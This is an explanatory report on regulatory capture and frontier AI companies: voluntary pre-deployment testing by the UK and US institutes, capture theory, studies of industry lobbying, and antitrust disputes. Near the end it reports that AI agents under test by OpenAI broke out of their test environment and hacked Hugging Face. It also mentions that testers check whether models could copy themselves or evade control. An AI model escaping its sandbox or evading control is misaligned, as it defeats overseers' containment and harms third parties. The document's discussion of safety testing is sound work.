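# Regulatory capture and AI companies: do developers trade early model testing for favourable treatment?

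## What early evaluation is and what would count as regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is repeatedly steered, in practice, away from the public interest and towards the interest of the regulated industry. Economists and political scientists developed the idea by studying railways, airlines, trucking and banks. Critics now apply it to artificial intelligence, especially to frontier developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable general-purpose models.

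These companies let government scientists examine new models before release, mostly under voluntary agreements, and they lobby the same governments on copyright, safety rules and access to markets. Critics suspect that the companies get favourable policy in return for the testing access. Judging whether they do requires knowing what the testing involves and setting a standard of proof that not every lobbying success would meet.

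### How early evaluation works

Early evaluation, also called pre-deployment evaluation, begins when a developer gives outside testers access to a model that the public cannot yet use. Commercial models refuse many dangerous requests, so testing only the commercial version would measure its refusals more than its underlying ability. Developers therefore frequently give US testers models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) of agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST is the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, the US testing body. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

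The testers then try to find out what harm the model could help someone do, and how easily a user could get round its safeguards. The research questions of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) include how far a model can assist a cyber attack, how well its safeguards prevent misuse, and whether it could copy itself or evade attempts to control it. CAISI concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Specialists from elsewhere in the US government can take part. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released.

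The developer decides what to do after an evaluation. NIST refers to "voluntary product improvements", and some of what the public learns comes from the developers' own safety documents, called model cards or system cards. In July 2026 Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for its Mythos and Fable models each listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. Developers told British MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But the companies set different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

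Neither testing body can stop a release, though governments sometimes can by other means. In 2026 the US administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, and it delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI appears to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but Transformer found little sign that the results influenced the decision. A June 2026 executive order asks participating developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other early users get them (Federation of American Scientists, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, 2026), but that framework is also voluntary.

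### The two testing bodies

The British government founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to reflect a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said its work would not change. AISI says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff.

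The Biden administration set up CAISI, also in 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and by November 2026 had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The agreements with developers predate the second renaming. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that the centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI. Transformer estimated that AISI had almost six times the centre's funding, a smaller gap than the Associated Press reported, and more than three times its staff.

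In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. His successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. In November two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the centre's staff were now expected to report informally to a White House office. Such political control differs from control by industry, but some critics fear that the White House would mute findings to please technology companies.

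AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on developers' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the same complaint in November 2026 in *Guardrails for growth*, which lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British safeguards. The MPs want a separate regulator that could delay or prohibit a release, with AISI supplying the technical evidence. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had said in August that the government would consider compulsory testing if it seemed necessary, according to ITPro's *Reports*. CAISI is no stronger than AISI, since it lacks permanent legal standing and nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to it.

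A testing body that writes no rules cannot write them to favour a company, so a charge of capture has to concern the ministers, legislators and departments that do write them. But a government that wants early access to models and cannot compel it has a reason to keep the companies that provide it content.

### Why industries seek regulation

The modern theory of capture starts with the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries, as a rule, acquire their regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. Stigler identified four ways an industry may want the state to use its power to coerce, which no firm shares: a direct subsidy, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that hold back substitutes or promote complementary products, and price-fixing. An industry often prefers control over entry to a subsidy, because a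 subsidy would attract new firms that take a share of it.

Stigler's best illustration is the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana capped the payload at 7,000 pounds for trucks serving two or more railway stations, which competed with the railway, and at 14,000 pounds for trucks serving only one. Across the states, limits were looser where farms had more trucks, where roads were better and where rail journeys were longer, since trucks competed poorly over long distances. Those factors accounted for about half the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. A further test, on occupational licensing, gave results that he called "not robust".

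To explain why voters put up with regulatory capture, Stigler drew partly on the economist Mancur Olson's idea that compact groups of producers find it easier to act together, as ProMarket (2021) recounts.

Suppose a proposed rule would bring five firms £20 million each and cost 30 million people £4 each. The firms would gain £100 million and the public would lose £120 million, leaving the country £20 million worse off. A campaign for the rule costs £5 million, or £1 million per firm, and five firms can agree in one meeting how to split the bill. Even if the campaign raises the chance of success by only ten percentage points, each firm can expect to gain £2 million for its £1 million. A member of the public can save at most £4, which is hardly enough to justify an hour reading the consultation paper. About 17p from everybody would fund an equally large campaign against the rule, but somebody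 would have to collect it, and people who didn't pay would get the same protection as those who did.

The example applies less well when the losers are also organised. Stigler expected cohesive opposition to delay licensing, and he found that states with more livestock relative to their rural population were later to license vets, whose customers were livestock farmers. In AI policy, a fight over copyright sets developers against publishers and record companies, which can also hire lobbyists. Safety rules protect the public at large, which is harder to organise, so firms have the advantage.

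Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese observe in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, and he left the inner workings of agencies largely unexplored. Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, reviewed later models that address those workings. In the central model, a regulator answers to politicians and oversees a firm that knows more about its own business than either of them. The review also covers revolving doors (the movement of staff between regulator and industry), lobbying by supplying information, and coercive pressure. The information problem is acute for frontier AI, where the company knows the unreleased model best and decides who may look at it.

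### What a charge of capture has to prove

Observers diagnose capture far too readily, in the view of Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Under their definition, regulation must turn away from the public interest consistently or repeatedly, and it must do so "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone alleging capture therefore has to produce:

- an account of the public interest specific enough that argument or evidence could show it to be wrong;
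- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

A rule does not meet this standard just because it profits an industry, since the profit could be a coincidence, the result of a mistake or a by-product of serving the public. Motive is not enough either. Carpenter and Moss cite as a warning an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the new railway commission. Olney wrote that the commission's supervision was "almost entirely nominal" and that it would come to share the railways' view as it aged. The letter shows only that one interested observer predicted capture, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that capture happened. An embarrassing email from an AI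 company would need to be interpreted with the same care.

One objection to Carpenter and Moss's definition is that almost no case could meet it. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls it exceptionally demanding because the public interest is so hard to identify, and Carpenter and Moss concede this in a footnote. The closest they come to a proven case is the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which by Stigler's account had not let in a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938, and even there they find proof of industry intent elusive. So if the evidence against AI companies falls short of this standard, that is far from showing that no capture occurred. *Regulation and Regulatory Capture*, citing Dal Bó, gives a looser definition of capture as a process in which firms influence and manipulate the authorities that supervise them, with no separate requirement to show a loss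 to the public. That definition is easier to apply, but it covers almost any successful lobbying.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish between weak and strong capture. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off than it would be with none. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or replaced it entirely. The distinction depends on the effect on the public, so even a regulator that thinks only of the industry's interests could be weakly captured. In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter suggest that most regulatory systems, perhaps all, are weakly captured, and that strong capture is far less common.

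The distinction is hard to apply to AI, because much of the complaint is about rules that governments have never made. With so little regulation in place, asking whether it is "worse than no regulation" tells us little. Carpenter and Moss's concept of corrosive capture fits better. It describes firms making regulation less robust than the legislature intended or than the public interest would recommend. Carpenter and Moss think the term suits a regulator that quietly stops enforcing better than deregulation that voters have endorsed at elections. It would therefore be hard to apply to a government that campaigned on light rules for AI and then delivered them.

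### Four relationships that can look alike

Capture is an outcome, and companies could achieve it without any trade involving access. A trade also isn't always capture, since a government might give up something small for safety information worth far more. Carpenter and Moss discuss implicit bribes, threats of retaliation and the slow adoption of an industry's outlook as mechanisms of capture. Applying these to model testing suggests four distinct relationships, each with its own evidence.

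In ordinary lobbying, a company presses its case through consultations, meetings and political spending, and its cooperation with testers plays no part. If a company is only lobbying, the record would show officials sometimes rejecting its arguments and treating companies similarly whether or not they share models. Evidence that officials discussed testing access while settling an unrelated policy would count against this explanation. Lobbying can still lead to capture if it repeatedly defeats the public interest.

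In an explicit exchange, a company agrees to give the government access to its models for testing in return for a specific favour. Confirming this would require a document, or testimony from someone who was present, showing that one was conditional on the other. Finding the two together is not enough. For example, the press release that announced AISI's new name in February 2025 also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow, but this shows only that the government chose to publicise them together. The best evidence against an exchange would be a company that kept supplying models after ministers had refused what it wanted. A published agreement that mentions no favour would also be evidence against an exchange, though weaker if other terms remain secret.

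The implicit bargain, an understanding that a government could lose its access if it adopts policies the companies dislike, is harder to test. Nobody writes it down, so the evidence has to come from officials' private reasoning or from a pattern in how access changes. An internal memo advising a minister to soften a bill for fear of losing access would be strong confirmation. So would access that repeatedly shrank after decisions the companies disliked and recovered after concessions. If a government imposed costly rules and the companies kept providing models, that would cast serious doubt on the theory.

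A pattern in the timing of access counts as evidence of a bargain only once pressure from another government has been ruled out. In September 2026, AISI relayed a statement from Anthropic that only organisations in the United States could use its new model, Mythos 5.1. According to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, reports that month said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. Someone comparing only dates could instead have looked for a British policy that had annoyed Anthropic.

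Dependence on companies for models, expertise or staff may soften a government's judgement without any bargain or request. Narayan acknowledged this reliance in October 2026, saying that anyone using "someone else's technology" had to be clear-eyed about how permanent any arrangement was. Some senior staff also come from the industry. AISI's chief technology officer used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and CAISI's head of AI safety once led work there on model alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended. These facts establish reliance, but evidence of softer judgement would have to come from the work itself, such as milder findings about the companies that supply the most access, or officials who never seriously consider an option the industry dislikes. Blunt published findings about those same companies would count against it, which is one reason CAISI's silence since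 June makes the question harder to settle.

Dependence can also do the same damage as capture without meeting the definition. Carpenter and Moss accept that regulators may absorb an industry's way of thinking, but they call this capture only if it harms the public and the firms deliberately brought it about.

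## The view that large AI companies are capturing their overseers

Researchers and campaigners who believe capture is already under way argue that a few companies influence every stage of regulation: the research that identifies a danger, the news coverage that explains it, the hearings where legislators learn about it, and the enforcement of any resulting law. They rarely allege a secret deal. In their view, this influence leads governments to describe the public interest in the companies' terms. They see voluntary model testing as part of the problem, because it makes the industry look supervised while the companies keep control of the arrangement.

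*Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, published in 2025 by the AI Now Institute, a critic of the technology industry's power, makes the argument bluntly. It argues that most work on AI safety has been voluntary and led by industry, and that companies such as Scale AI and Anthropic set, or helped to set, many of the standards at the British and American testing bodies. Its evidence on Anthropic is thin. It cites the company's August 2024 agreement with the American testing body on research, testing and evaluation, but agreeing to be tested does not show that Anthropic helped to set the standards.

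The institute's case is stronger when it compares what companies said with what they later did. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing that regulation was "essential". Fifteen months later OpenAI was lobbying against SB 1047, a California bill that would have set documentation and review requirements for the largest developers' most advanced models. Anthropic opposed the bill at first, then wrote to the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain. Eight Democratic members of Congress warned that the bill would damage California's "innovation economy", and the governor vetoed it.

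### Counting tactics in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) set out to list and count the industry's tactics. By "Big AI" they mean both newer developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and older technology companies that have reorganised themselves around AI, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news reports, and the team also drew on earlier research into the tobacco, oil and pharmaceutical industries. They identified 27 patterns of influence, which they call mechanisms of capture, in five groups.

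| Group | Patterns |
|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | Lobbying; private meetings outside lobbying rules; political contributions; economic threats against a government |
| Conflicting involvement | Revolving door; involvement in rule-making without a mandate; officials' stakes in companies they oversee |
| Market influence | Setting standards through consortia; setting standards through market dominance; recruiting smaller firms to oppose a policy; economic threats against competitors |
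| Elusion of law | Disregarding laws; misinterpreting laws; relocating development or labour; exploiting weak jurisdictions; retaliating against whistleblowers or authorities; bribery |
| Epistemic and discourse influence | Sponsoring events; funding research and education; public campaigns; hyping technology; playing the victim; playing down harms; speculative studies; ethics washing (posing as a guardian of safety or ethics without acting on it); governments adopting industry's framing; passing off private interests as public ones |

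The team then looked for these patterns in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection that researchers had shared in a private discussion forum. For the other 75, they searched Google News for coverage of AI policy in the United States, the EU and the UK during three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around the AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. From the 24,629 results, they kept only articles from Reuters, which scored highest in an analysis of news sites' reliability, and used headline keywords to cut the list to 683. They then read the headlines, narrowed the list to 181 and sampled 75 of those.

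Two members of the team read each article separately and noted the patterns they saw. They chose exactly the same patterns for only 21 of the 100 articles, and for 35 they had none in common. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped any pattern they couldn't agree on. This method is reasonable, but the low initial agreement suggests that another team using the same list might arrive at a noticeably different total.

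The final count was 249 instances, 79 in the forum articles and 170 in the Reuters ones. All 25 forum articles contained at least one pattern, as did 64 of the 75 from Reuters. The most common kind was influence over public debate and knowledge, followed by what the team calls elusion of law, in which companies disregarded or misinterpreted existing laws. Companies disregarded laws in about 17% of the articles and misinterpreted them in about 14%, mostly laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour.

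Almost half the articles also reported an argument used to justify the industry's position. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15). Appeals to the national interest, including the need to win an AI race, came third, and competitiveness came fourth (12).

How often a tactic appears depends heavily on how the articles were chosen. Lobbying features in 40% of the forum articles (ten) and 3% of the Reuters ones (two). Perhaps Reuters seldom reports lobbying, or perhaps the researchers shared stories because they exposed it. The Reuters sample is also skewed, because articles could qualify by having "openai", "musk" or "antitrust" in the headline, which favours stories about companies and their disputes. The count shows that all these tactics occur and that reporters keep coming across them, but it doesn't measure what share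 of AI policymaking they account for. Birhane and colleagues write that they do not try to measure the extent of capture.

The team uses some of its strongest language about governments, which it accuses of complicity. It says officials take part in capture as well as being its targets, by repeating the industry's arguments, tolerating job moves between regulators and companies and, in four of the reported cases, holding stakes in companies while in office. Public bodies also depend on the largest firms' infrastructure, and many governments' growth plans rely on AI. The team's wider examples include the delay to Britain's AI bill, the European Commission president's call for deregulation, and enforcement cases that the US administration has halted or dropped. The team wants policymakers to treat the combined influence of companies and governments as an emergency.

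Complicity fits awkwardly with Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, which requires intent on the industry's part. A minister who wants data centres built may talk about red tape unprompted. The list treats a government's adoption of industry framing as itself a pattern of capture, so the label doesn't distinguish a minister whom lobbyists persuaded from one who already agreed with them. Elusion of law raises a different problem, because a company that breaks privacy law harms the public but doesn't necessarily influence any regulator. The team argues that repeated violations cast doubt on enforcement, and that the industry may come to operate by its own rules in practice. That is plausible, but proving it would require evidence about what enforcers did and why.

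### The channels that policy experts describe

For their earlier study of the United States, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) used anonymous interviews because much industry influence goes unreported in newspapers. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, with a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and experts at think tanks and advocacy groups. Four interviews were with Europeans. They approached nobody then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose AI. Like Carpenter and Moss, they count industry influence as capture only if it produces policy against the public interest.

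Most of the experts feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. They mentioned exemptions for particular companies, reliance on self-regulation, and requirements that apply to businesses using a model but not to its developer. Some worried that regulation would serve certain goals and neglect others. Only three discussed the possibility that companies would use regulation to hold back competitors, which was Stigler's original concern. The experts agreed less on what regulation should achieve. They named 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven.

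Interviewees most often said that companies exert influence through agenda-setting, which means shaping which problems and solutions policymakers consider. This answer came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. One example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, a voluntary framework that ties stricter safeguards to more capable models. An executive at a US think tank thought such announcements in effect set the agenda for regulation because they offer legislators a ready-made approach. Companies also tell policymakers that regulation would let China win the AI race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) coins the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the claim that countries must abandon safety oversight to win this race, and notes that governments make this claim as well as companies.

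Advocacy, which came up in 13 interviews, means pressing a case directly, whether in formal meetings or over dinner. A think-tank executive told Wei and colleagues that 77% of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered in 2023 were with industry. Trade associations also lobby, generally against any regulation of general-purpose AI, so a company can support rules in public while its association opposes them.

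Academic capture came up in ten interviews. Universities can rarely afford the computing power that research on large models needs, so their researchers turn to the companies that own it and may come to prefer questions those companies find useful. One AI ethics researcher described asking a small group of outspoken critics of corporate influence at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing, how many had ever had ties to DeepMind. A large proportion had. Birhane and colleagues presented their own study at the same conference in 2026, and they list technology companies among its major sponsors. The researcher's account suggests that few specialists are wholly independent of the industry, though past ties don't make anyone's research wrong.

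Information management, which means controlling what outsiders can learn, came up in nine interviews. For example, OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, even though other developers were still publishing such data. This channel is the most relevant to early evaluation, where the developer knows the model best.

Status came up in seven interviews. Some legislators want to be seen with "the cool tech CEO", as one interviewee put it, while some executives dismiss outside experts as out of date. The media also came up in seven interviews. Companies pay for sponsored articles and host events with news outlets, although two interviewees pointed out that some outlets are strongly hostile to the industry. Fewer interviewees cited donations and personal networks. A few worried that private auditors of AI systems, who attend the same events as the companies they assess, may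 come to share their outlook.

These numbers count the interviews in which experts treated a channel as important, not how much the channel changed policy. The sample was small, and Wei and colleagues found some of the experts through their own contacts. Most of the interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time, and Wei and colleagues explicitly warn against concluding from the study that it was. However, the interviews took place in early 2024, before the veto of SB 1047 and a new administration's repeal of the main federal order on AI safety, so the same experts might answer differently today.

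### Safety testing as an argument against regulation

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can also use safety work to resist regulation. They build on a 2003 paper by the legal scholar Tim Wu, who described two ways in which computer code can reduce a law's burden on the people subject to it. Code can help them avoid the law, as when a company encrypts customers' data and then claims that privacy rules no longer apply to the data. Yew and Judge argue that technology can also help change the law or prevent a new one, and they put model evaluations in this category.

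Their argument rests on two claims that companies make about evaluations. The first is that the tests are rigorous enough to detect when a model has become dangerous, so relying on a company's promise to add safeguards at that point seems safe. The second is that the science of testing is too young to support binding rules. OpenAI told officials in 2023 that evaluation practices were "nascent" and urged governments to help develop them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote of SB 1047 that the science's immaturity was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". The obvious remedy for a young science is more research. When government institutes and universities do that research, they make the tests more respectable, which strengthens the case for relying on voluntary promises.

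Yew and Judge therefore worry that institutes such as AISI could shift from making AI safe to persuading the public that private arrangements are enough. They compare the situation to that of the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the banks whose bonds they rated. The pressure on AISI would come through its access to models, and because many results are secret, it is difficult for outsiders to check whether its judgement has softened. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* gives some support to this worry. Many evaluators told the British research institute that current practices suited companies better than the public or regulators, because commercial incentives favour tests of performance and of risks to a company's reputation.

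AISI has rejected the idea that its tests are a seal of approval. Looking back on its first year, the AI Safety Institute, as it then was, wrote that the tests were not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorsed a model's safety. It said they were meant to give governments evidence for deciding whether, when and how to intervene. In a separate account of its methods, it called safety testing "a nascent science", a description that Yew and Judge find suspicious when companies use it.

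The companies did not invent the premise, and the disagreement is about what follows from it. Someone can consistently believe that today's tests provide useful warnings and that a legislature shouldn't write them into law yet. But the companies that recommend waiting also benefit from the delay. Yew and Judge do not claim that evaluations fail to protect anyone, only that policymakers should notice both functions.

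### Who testified before the Senate

Agenda-setting is easier to study when it happens in public hearings. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. The paper's witness list places eight of the 21 solely in the technology industry, among them Altman, Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Five more had some past or present tie to the industry, including William Saunders, who had already left OpenAI, and the other eight were academics, media representatives and one state official. These numbers support a weaker claim than Leach's statement that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry.

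Leach identifies three ideas that ran through the hearings and together narrowed the options: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies must lead it in keeping with American values. Altman presented a choice between releasing systems gradually, so that society could adapt, and building something very powerful in secret and releasing it all at once. Leach calls this a false choice because a government could also slow development or limit the companies' power. IBM's Christina Montgomery urged Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Rijul Gupta, who runs the deepfake-detection company DeepMedia, contrasted America's market-driven approach with China's state-driven one and warned against copying China.

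Senators often spoke in similar terms. Altman told them AI might one day help cure cancer, but current systems could not. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without the caveat. He also said he did not expect a pause in development, although some experts had called for one.

Leach concludes that senators took these ideas from the industry, but the order of events doesn't always fit. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that nobody could put the genie back in the bottle, while the Nvidia executive whom Leach quotes using the same image appeared at the third. Senator Chris Coons spoke about AI and Chinese values at the first hearing, before Gupta did at the fifth. The most extravagant promise came from an academic, Stuart Russell, who valued human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more and had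 signed an open letter calling for a pause. The hearings show that legislators and executives shared assumptions, but not where those assumptions came from, and some of them are much older than the AI industry.

### From attempted influence to changed policy

Capture also requires a change in policy, and the closest these studies come to a before-and-after comparison is with the EU's AI Act. In its 2021 response to a consultation on the draft, Google asked lawmakers to make clear that the law did not cover open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and reuse. The final Act exempts systems released under free and open-source licences, apart from high-risk systems and certain other categories. Yew and Judge report that Google also argued in its response that privacy-protecting techniques should take priority and would make it hard to comply with some of the draft's data requirements.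 The final law does not explicitly exempt those techniques, although it allows for trade secrets in what developers must disclose about their data.

Google got one of these exemptions outright and didn't get the other, as one would expect of a company with influence but not control. Even the exemption it got is weak evidence of capture on its own, because lawmakers might have protected open-source software anyway, and people dispute whether the exemption harms the public. The same is true of the governor's veto of SB 1047, a bill that companies fought.

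Birhane and colleagues concede that their results do not show correlations or causal effects between the tactics and regulatory outcomes, and offer them as a source of hypotheses. In the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, a researcher similarly declines to claim that attempts at capture have disenfranchised citizens, but adds that the former "certainly seems to hint at the latter". However, the conclusion of Birhane and colleagues' paper says the findings show the "breadth and depth of regulatory capture". The variety of tactics does show breadth, but depth would have to mean effects on policy, which the study did not measure.

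Critics reasonably respond to demands for stronger proof by pointing out that most information about industry influence is private and that political influence is hard to quantify, which is why Wei and colleagues used interviews. Requiring complete proof before anyone can act would benefit companies that keep their dealings private. Yew and Judge point to related research that likens calls for "evidence-based" AI policy to the tobacco industry's delaying tactics. This is a good argument for disclosure and for precautions against capture, but it doesn't show that capture has occurred, because secrecy would look much the same whether the lobbying behind it had succeeded or failed.

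### Whether the studies document a trade

Neither Birhane and colleagues nor Wei and colleagues document a case in which a company traded early evaluation for a favour. Yew and Judge, who don't allege one either, argue that companies gain credibility from working with testers, which would benefit the companies even if ministers promised nothing in return. The AI Now Institute's complaint about industry-led expertise is also more about dependence than a bargain.

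The two studies that catalogue tactics were also ill-suited to finding a trade. The interviews by Wei and colleagues ended six months before the US institute signed its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so American officials did not yet have that testing access to lose. None of the experts interviewed named private threats as an important channel, and the study left threats out of its discussion as less relevant to the United States.

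Birhane and colleagues covered a later period, and their list includes bribery and economic threats against governments, either of which might apply to an explicit exchange. But they decided during the work to count only explicit threats, after one reader had labelled as a threat a report that the French developer Mistral was using a defence partnership to build closer ties with the German government. They then removed that label. An implicit bargain over access to new models would therefore not count as a threat, even if a newspaper had reported it.

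## The view that safety rules protect the largest companies

Free-market critics of AI regulation also fear capture, but they expect it to bring more rules rather than fewer. In their view, large developers support strict safety laws because those laws will hurt competitors more. On this account, the favour would be a law forcing every rival through the same tests, rather than something a developer receives in exchange for letting testers in.

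The argument runs as follows:

1. Complying with safety rules has fixed costs, such as audits, lawyers and reports, which depend little on a company's size.
2. Large developers can easily pay them.
3. Smaller rivals can't, and nor can many developers of open models, which anyone may download and run.
4. Strict rules therefore leave large developers with less competition, whatever their motives for supporting the rules.

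Suppose compliance costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $40 million. If several such start-ups close and their customers bring the large company another $50 million in profit, the rule leaves it $30 million better off. If none of them closes, the large company loses $20 million. Economists call supporting a rule because it hurts competitors more a strategy of "raising rivals' costs".

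The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, thinks AI companies have good reason to want this protection. It cites research that found technical leadership moving between five or six companies, with another ten close behind, and it says quality-adjusted prices for generative AI have fallen by about 80% since 2023. Companies under that much pressure may turn to the state for help, and the largest already have lobbyists and contacts. But R Street gives no figures for the cost of complying with AI rules, so the size of the fixed costs is still uncertain.

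Metcalf (2025), cited in Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), argues that AI is prone to capture because of rapid innovation, information asymmetry and the concentration of resources. Regulators' knowledge goes out of date quickly, so they have to ask the companies for information, and only a few companies can afford to supply the experts. Dickinson, a law professor, concludes that legislatures should mostly leave AI to general law on fraud, negligence and contracts, because laws written for one technology entrench the firms that already dominate it.

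These features make industry influence likely but don't determine its direction. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) treats the risk of capture as a reason to regulate early, before dominant positions become entrenched, while *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats it as a reason not to create a central AI regulator. R Street would also rely on private bodies that compete to set and enforce standards. It cites credit-rating agencies as evidence that this can work well, whereas Yew and Judge cite them as a warning.

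### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle explained in 1983 how a moral campaign can serve a commercial interest. Many American states once banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the bans on religious grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, got more business when legal shops closed. Politicians could side with the Baptists in public while enriching the bootleggers, and the two groups never had to meet. Yandle also thought such coalitions produced worse laws than the alternatives. A Sunday tax on alcohol, for example, might have reduced drinking as much as a ban while raising public money.

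R Street casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers. It considers many of the advocates sincere and thinks it would be unfair to accuse them of seeking capture. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) goes further and argues that Anthropic plays both roles. Anthropic would voluntarily accept permanent outside evaluators and wants governments to require them of its competitors. Il Foglio argues that this commitment becomes a competitive advantage only once the state extends it to everyone.

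In later work Yandle distinguished coalitions whose members act independently from those in which the bootleggers fund the Baptists. Some critics allege funding ties in AI. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Such ties are a good reason to ask who should choose the evaluators. They don't show that a company's commercial interest shaped anyone's findings, because people who believe AI is dangerous may well start, fund and work for the same small group of organisations.

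The coalition that Yandle's model predicts exists. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said both large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and outside audits. However, the same coalition would form if audits were simply a good idea that large companies could accept.

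### Sacks's accusation and the antitrust dispute

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic on X of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering, and blamed it for a wave of state legislation that he said was hurting start-ups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that start-ups were among its most important customers, and that it had supported exempting businesses with annual revenue below $500 million from SB 53, California's law on transparency about AI safety. The exemption is the better defence, because the point about customers applies only to start-ups that build products on Anthropic's models, and not to those that train their own and compete with it.

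The dispute grew in September 2026, after Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Amodei warned that more capable agents might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within six to 12 months. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he proposed placing evaluators with employee-like access inside every frontier company, setting common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and then attempting global coordination.

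American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI agreed with him about slowing down, but its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and didn't need a waiver. Earlier in 2026, senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. By October, companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

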